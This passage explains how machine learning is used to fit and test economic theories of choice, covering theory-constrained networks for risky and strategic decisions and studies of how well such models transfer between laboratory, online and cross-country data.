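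A third option is to fit the theory itself with machine learning. In *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky rewrite BEAST as a differentiable function, so that a computer can learn its parameters from large data sets by the same step-by-step method that trains a neural network. Each learned parameter keeps its psychological meaning.

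### Learning the primitives of an economic model

Economists call the quantities that a model takes as given, such as tastes, beliefs and attitudes to risk, its primitives. Any primitive that the theory leaves open could be learned from data. For example, Reichman and colleagues discuss choices between streams of payments, where a person prefers x₁, x₂, … to y₁, y₂, … if Σ D(t)·xₜ is at least Σ D(t)·yₜ, and D(t) is the weight of a payment at time t. Exponential discounting sets D(t) = δᵗ, and another well-known formula gives extra weight to the present. With enough data on people's choices, a researcher could learn D directly and see which formula it resembles.

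A primitive can also vary from person to person. Suppose that a shop models the chance that a customer buys as

1 / (1 + e^−(a(X) − b(X)·price))

where two networks calculate a customer's liking for the product, a, and sensitivity to its price, b, from the customer's characteristics X. For a customer with a = 2 and b = 0.5, the chance is 50% at a price of 4 and 38% at a price of 5. An economist can interpret b as in any demand model, and can compare it between groups of customers.

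The data must contain enough variation to separate the primitives. If the shop always charges this kind of customer 4, then a = 4 and b = 1 fit equally as well as a = 2 and b = 0.5. Double machine learning fails in the same way when the other variables determine the variable of interest. The equation gives a 5% chance of buying at a price of 10, but if the shop has never charged more than 5, that figure comes from the equation's assumed form.

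Zhu, Peterson and colleagues applied the approach to strategic choice in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024). They recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people in 2,416 games. Both players in each game chose between two actions, and they received no feedback between games.

Their starting point was a relative of the cognitive hierarchy model, with a limited number of reasoning steps, risk aversion and errors. The chance of choosing action A is

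1 / (1 + e^−η(EU(A) − EU(B)))

where EU is the expected utility of an action, given what the player believes the opponent will do. If A is better by 10 units, a player with η = 0.2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one with η = 0.05 only 62%. Another parameter describes how error-prone the player believes the opponent to be.

The best such model had a completeness of 82% when its parameter values were the same for every game. The Nash equilibrium, which assumes that all players reason perfectly and expect others to do the same, reached 24%. Zhu and colleagues then let networks calculate the parameters from the eight payoffs of each game. Completeness rose to 97% when networks calculated the steps of reasoning, the player's own errors and the player's beliefs about the opponent's errors. It was 96% when they fixed the reasoning at two steps and let only the two error parameters vary. The player's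 own errors mattered more than the beliefs about the opponent. All these figures may be too high, because the benchmark for 100% was another neural network, not a lookup table.

The result is easier to interpret than the mixture weights for gambles, because the networks return a few numbers per game, each with a definite role in the equation. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the hidden calculation of η with a readable one. They ran a lasso regression of the network's η on features of the games and combined the selected features into a complexity index. The index includes the number of reasoning steps needed to find the equilibrium, the difficulty of the trade-offs, the size and variance of the payoffs, and the inequality between the players.

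A low η need not mean that a game is hard. The model uses the same formula for risk aversion in every game. If that formula overstates the differences between large payoffs, the network can compensate by lowering η in games that have them, and payoff size is part of the index. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for evidence beyond the choices used to fit the model. In the main experiment, people took longer over games with a higher index (a correlation of 0.21). In a preregistered experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, the index had a correlation of 0.23 with response time and 0.24 with people's doubts about whether they had chosen well. Choices in the more complex games also responded less to differences in expected utility. These correlations support interpreting a low η as a sign of difficulty, but they are weak enough that other factors may also influence η.

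### How much of the interpretation the data support

A neural network built into a theory produces a curve for u even when the theory is wrong, and the curve then compensates for some of the theory's error. Suppose that people value money in proportion to its amount but treat a 10% chance as if it were 20%. A researcher offers them a 10% chance of 100 francs, which they value at 20, and a 50% chance of 20 francs, which they value at 10. Expected utility fits both answers perfectly with u(100) = 200 and u(20) = 20. The researcher would report that people value 100 francs ten times as much as 20 francs, when they actually value it five times as much.

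The mistake becomes clear when people are asked about one more gamble. They value a 50% chance of 100 francs at 50 francs, but the fitted curve predicts 100. Varying payoffs and probabilities independently, which is possible with computer-generated problems, therefore matters as much as the number of participants. Such gambles show whether a constraint is false, but what a curve means depends entirely on the equation.

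The nested model classes of Peterson and colleagues are a good check on this, because comparing each class with a larger one shows how much predictive accuracy the smaller one loses. By that standard, plain expected utility and prospect theory are misspecified, so the shapes of their best-fitting curves depend on which gambles the researchers chose, just as the slope of the wheat line depended on which fields were in the sample.

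Models with different interpretations can pass the check. The mixture model and the models based on BEAST both predict choices between gambles very well, but they describe how people choose quite differently. In the mixture model, people take the stated payoffs and probabilities as given and transform them. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, interpret BEAST as a model of people who doubt the descriptions, recall similar situations, and choose what worked best in those situations.

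Experiments can distinguish the two accounts because the mixture model takes only the two gambles as input, so it predicts the same choices however much experience a person has had with them. Plonsky and colleagues cite several experiments in which feedback strongly changed choices even though the description already gave every payoff and probability. These results favour BEAST for repeated choices, but the mixture model may still better describe choices that people make once.

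Erev and colleagues also note that prospect theory is still gaining citations despite its poor results in the competitions, perhaps because researchers value it for understanding rather than prediction. They doubt that deeply understanding a model that predicts badly has much value, but they accept that a complex winning algorithm may add little understanding either. Among other things, they propose additional competitions that reward explanatory value, for example by asking for a one-page description of each model. The four curves of the mixture model would fit on one page, but to fit its two networks, someone would have to replace them with a short rule, as Zhu and colleagues did for the errors in games, and measure how much accuracy was lost.

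## Transfer tests: does the relationship hold in data from elsewhere?

Most of the evidence for the mixture model of risky choice comes from one collection of choices made online. Peterson and colleagues measured the model's error on gambles left out of the fitting, but the choices on those gambles came from the same kind of participants, with the same instructions and pay.

Test error within one data set reveals overfitting to accidental patterns, because these don't recur in the left-out cases, but it can't reveal patterns that come from how the researchers collected the data, because these do. If a quarter of the participants click at random and 90% of the attentive ones prefer gamble A, the recorded share is 0.75 · 90% + 0.25 · 50% = 80%. A network that has learned to predict these recorded shares will do very well on other gambles from the same website, better than a correct theory of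 what attentive people want, even though its prediction for gamble A is ten points too low for attentive people.

A transfer test can show whether a relationship holds in data from elsewhere. The researcher fits a model to data from one source and measures its error on data from another, where the people, questions or procedure may differ.

### Risky choices in the laboratory and online

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. Their laboratory data are choices between gambles that students at two Israeli universities made for the 2015 and 2018 competitions to predict such choices. Their online data are the large collection that Peterson and colleagues gathered on Mechanical Turk. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, on test problems from each source.

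| Model | Fitted to | Laboratory, 2015 | Laboratory, 2018 | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, the hand-built theory | Laboratory | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with features from psychology | Laboratory | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Laboratory | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest with features from psychology | Online | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Online | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
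| Network without pretraining | Online | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

The network fitted to the 2015 laboratory data predicted new laboratory problems best, including those from 2018, but it had the highest error online. Its typical error rose from 7 to 17 percentage points. Every model fitted to the online data also did worse in the laboratory than online.

BEAST predicted online choices only slightly better than the network did, so its basis in theory did little to help it transfer. The forest fitted to the laboratory data had the lowest online error of the three, probably because averaging over many trees pulls its predictions towards the middle, and online choices were closer to an even split than laboratory choices.

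### An interpretable model of the difference between two networks

Thomas and colleagues wanted to know why the laboratory and online data differed, but the two sets have few problems in common, so they couldn't compare people's answers directly. Instead, they took a network fitted to each set, computed both networks' predictions for each of the 14,568 online problems, and tried to explain the difference between the predictions.

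Linear regressions on the numbers that define the gambles, such as payoffs and probabilities, explained very little of the difference. When Thomas and colleagues added features that economists and psychologists had proposed, the squared error halved. The most useful features, such as the difference in expected value or the chance that one gamble pays more, all measure how much better one gamble is than the other.

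Stochastic dominance was another. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. For example, a gamble that pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90% dominates one that pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. In 95% of such problems in the laboratory, people chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%. These figures come from people's actual choices, so the pattern doesn't depend on the networks.

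Thomas and colleagues also computed Shapley values for the difference between the networks on each problem. They hoped to recover features such as dominance from these values but found no simple way to do so. The useful features came from earlier research on choice.

In every respect, online choices looked like weaker versions of laboratory choices. Thomas and colleagues therefore wrote a model with two parameters that turns the laboratory network's prediction p into an online prediction:

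online share = 0.28 · 0.5 + 0.72 · s(0.62 · log(p / (1 − p)))

Here s converts log-odds back into a probability. In this model, 28% of the participants guess, and the rest have the same preferences as the students but follow them less consistently. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people choose a gamble, the model predicts 76% online.

Two parameters reduced the online error from 2.77 to 1.53, closing about 70% of the gap to the best network fitted to the online data, which reached 1.00. They also reproduced the online network's predictions better than the linear regressions with all the features. The black boxes supplied predictions for problems that only one group had answered, and the interpretable model then described how those predictions differed.

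The two parameters were estimated from online choices, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it from laboratory data alone. The interpretation is also less certain than the fit, because the data contain only the share of choices for each gamble. Those shares would be the same if everyone guessed 28% of the time or if 28% of people always guessed. The two procedures differed in other ways. The students each made 750 choices and earned 45 shekels on average, while the online participants made 200 choices for $0.75 and a bonus.

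### What this changes in the earlier findings

Peterson and colleagues repeated their main comparisons on new participants from Prolific, another online platform. The results are therefore not specific to Mechanical Turk, but they may be specific to online studies.

The mixture model assumes that a fixed share of people choose a dominated gamble. That share is too high for the students, so it describes how people behaved in the experiment it was estimated from, not human choice in general.

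Random guessing may also have favoured the more flexible model classes. If 28% of people guess, no gamble can attract more than 86% of the choices, however good it is. The choice rule in the expected utility and prospect theory models has no such ceiling, so these models can only fit it by distorting their curves. An unconstrained network can learn it directly. Some of the accuracy that Peterson and colleagues attribute to the influence of the other gamble could therefore come from guessing.

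The findings about which gamble most people prefer are safer. Neither kind of noise in the two-parameter model moves the share choosing a gamble across 50%, so guessing makes preferences look weaker but doesn't reverse them.

Bourgin and colleagues had found that pretraining on BEAST made no difference once a network had all the online data. In the transfer test, however, the table shows that the pretrained network had a clearly lower error on the laboratory data, at 1.38 against 1.94 for 2015 and 1.56 against 2.38 for 2018. Pretraining on a theory might therefore still help a network predict new data when it no longer improves the test error on the original data. The evidence is weak, though, because BEAST's parameters had been tuned on the 2015 laboratory data, so the pretrained network had indirectly learned from the source it was tested on.

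Thomas and colleagues tested only the most flexible of Peterson's model classes, so it remains unclear whether networks with expected utility or prospect theory built in would transfer better. Success on other gambles also would not establish how people decide in daily life, as Constantin Rothkopf, one of the researchers, points out in TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024).

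### Forecasting the error in a new domain

Data from two sources can show that a model fails to transfer, but not how often models like it fail. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025) estimate that frequency using many sources, which they call domains. The domains are 44 groups of people from 14 papers in experimental economics, and each group has between 72 and 8,906 valuations of lotteries with two possible prizes.

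They fit a model to one domain, measure its error on another, and repeat this for all 44 · 43 = 1,892 ordered pairs. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these errors is a forecast interval for the error that a researcher would get by fitting the model to one domain and using it in a new one. They prove that the interval contains that error with a probability of at least

(2τ − 1) · (n − r) / (n + 1)

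where n is the number of domains, r is the number used for fitting, and τ is the upper percentile. Here this is 0.9 · 43/45 = 86%.

The proof assumes that the new domain comes from the same process as the others, so any of the 45 could equally well have been the new one. Of all ordered pairs of the 45 domains, 43/45 exclude the new domain, and 90% of those have errors inside the interval. The guarantee conservatively counts every pair that includes the new domain as a miss.

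Collecting more data within each domain doesn't improve this guarantee. It falls to 60% with five domains and to 30% with two, such as one laboratory and one website.

New domains may also differ systematically from those already studied. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues assume that each kind of domain can be up to Γ times more or less common in the new setting than among the old domains. They then widen the interval to cover the worst case and replace n + 1 in the formula with n + Γ². With Γ = 2, the wider interval still has an 81% guarantee.

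### Theories and black boxes across 44 groups of people

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two black boxes, a random forest and kernel regression. Expected utility has one parameter, for risk aversion, and the full version of cumulative prospect theory has four. Kernel regression predicts the value of a lottery mainly from similar lotteries in the data.

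When trained and tested within the same domain, the black boxes had lower cross-validated error than the theories in 38 of 44 domains, though usually not by much. The transfer results were different. The relative error in the table is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new domain. The exact figures for the intervals come from an earlier version of the paper, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023).

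| Model | Error within a domain (forest = 1) | Transfer error in dollars, 5th to 95th percentile | Relative error, 5th to 95th percentile | Relative error, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 4.4 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 1.06 | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 6.0 |
| Random forest | 1 | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 33.2 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 6.8 |

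When transfer goes well, the models perform similarly. When it goes badly, the black boxes' errors in dollars are about twice as large as those of the theories. Expected utility predicts worst within a domain but has the lowest relative error at the 95th percentile.

The forest had a lower transfer error than prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but it was rarely much better. In the worst case, its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. From the averages that Andrews and colleagues report for two groups of pairs, I calculate that the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's averages about 1.7.

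Nearly half of all the pairs come from one study that offered almost the same lotteries in 30 countries, so these averages depend on which papers supplied the data.

### New people or new lotteries

The black boxes are more flexible than the theories, but overfitting to one group of people is probably not the main reason they transferred worse. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation with the 30-country study. In 29 of the countries, participants valued the same 28 lotteries, so a transfer from one of these countries to another changes the people but not the questions. The forecast intervals for the error in dollars were indistinguishable across the theories and the black boxes. If overfitting were the main problem, the black boxes should have done worse here too.

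They then rearranged the same data so that each domain was one lottery, valued by people from all the countries. The theories transferred much better, by a wider margin than in the main analysis. This test puts forests at a disadvantage, because a forest fitted to a single lottery can only predict the same value for every other lottery. But the theories kept their advantage when the models could learn from three or five lotteries.

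A small example shows the difference. One group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and a model has to predict two other cases:

- Another group values the same lottery at $4. Expected utility and a decision tree both predict $3, so both are off by $1.
- A new lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3. Expected utility, with the aversion to risk that fits the first answer, predicts $10.87.

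The theory gains only in the second case, where it has to extrapolate to a new lottery. This agrees with Thomas and colleagues, who found that BEAST had no real advantage over the network when the laboratory and online problems were of the same kind but people answered them differently.

In the 2023 version, Andrews and colleagues also predicted the ratio of the forest's transfer error to prospect theory's, using only the lotteries and not how people had valued them. Their predictions had about 70% less squared error than a constant prediction. A decision tree with a single split captures much of the pattern. In three domains, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied, so a forest fitted to one of them has no data on how the size of a prize affects its value. These forests had on average 5.5 times the error of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for forests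 fitted to the other domains.

Extrapolating with a theory is safe only if its form is right outside the range of the data. In the invented wheat example, a straight line through the three least fertilised fields predicts 8.3 tonnes for the field with 150 kg of nitrogen, but that field yields 6.1. A decision tree that gives each of the three fields its own group comes closer, predicting 5.1 tonnes, the highest yield of the three.

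The comparison is also not the hardest test for black boxes. Andrews and colleagues used the default software settings for both, because choosing settings by cross-validation within the training domain made transfer worse. When they trained on three domains instead of one, the forest's interval shrank considerably, but the theories still did better. Andrews and colleagues did not test neural networks or forests with theory-based features.

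One such feature would be easy to add to a forest. For lotteries with only gains, both theories imply that doubling the prizes doubles the value, so a researcher could divide every amount by the larger prize before fitting. The forest could then use what it had learned about $10 lotteries to predict the value of $100 lotteries, while still learning from the data how people respond to probabilities.

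### Other subjects and other kinds of transfer

Liang treats portability, or how well a model predicts in new domains, as a third measure of a theory, alongside completeness and restrictiveness. She cites one similar result from outside the laboratory. In a 2019 study of payments to families who meet certain conditions, Michael Gechter and colleagues found that economic models gave better policy recommendations for new places than black boxes did. She considers this too little evidence to say how general the advantage is.

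*Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) applies the same distinction to ships' fuel consumption. One test uses a later year with the same population of ships, and the other uses cases outside the range of the training data in at least one respect. The paper measures error in total consumption. This suits a regulator who needs totals, but it is a weaker test of the relationship because overestimates for some ships can cancel underestimates for others. The intervals come from resampling the test ships while keeping the fitted models fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from fitting.

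Researchers can also try to make a black box more portable. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* applies the pretraining method of Bourgin and colleagues to option prices, with an economic model in place of BEAST. The pretrained network predicted substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. To test whether the theory also makes the network more portable, one would compare the two networks in market conditions absent from both networks' training data.

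The method of Andrews and colleagues also works for coefficients. A researcher can estimate a coefficient in each domain and record how much the estimates differ between pairs of domains. The percentiles of these differences give a forecast interval for how far the coefficient in a new domain will be from the original estimate. For the wheat farms, this would show that the slope depends on how much fertiliser local farmers use, which the confidence interval from a single region does not show.

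The meaning of such an interval depends on what counts as a domain. If each experimental site is a domain, the interval applies to a new site, which may belong to a paper already in the collection. If each paper is a domain, it applies to a new paper, with its own lotteries and procedures. Andrews and colleagues tried both definitions, and the black boxes transferred worse under each.

Predicting the effect of a new policy is harder because the period after the change differs systematically from the period before it. David Cox had this kind of prediction in mind when he objected to Breiman. Andrews and colleagues suggest using pairs of data sets from earlier policy changes, one from before and one from after each change. The forecast interval then shows how well models fitted before a change predicted what followed. This method requires data on several comparable changes.

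A coefficient that transfers between regions can still be confounded if the regions share the same confounding. For example, if farmers in every region put more fertiliser on their better soil, the coefficient would not transfer to an experiment that assigns fertiliser to fields at random.
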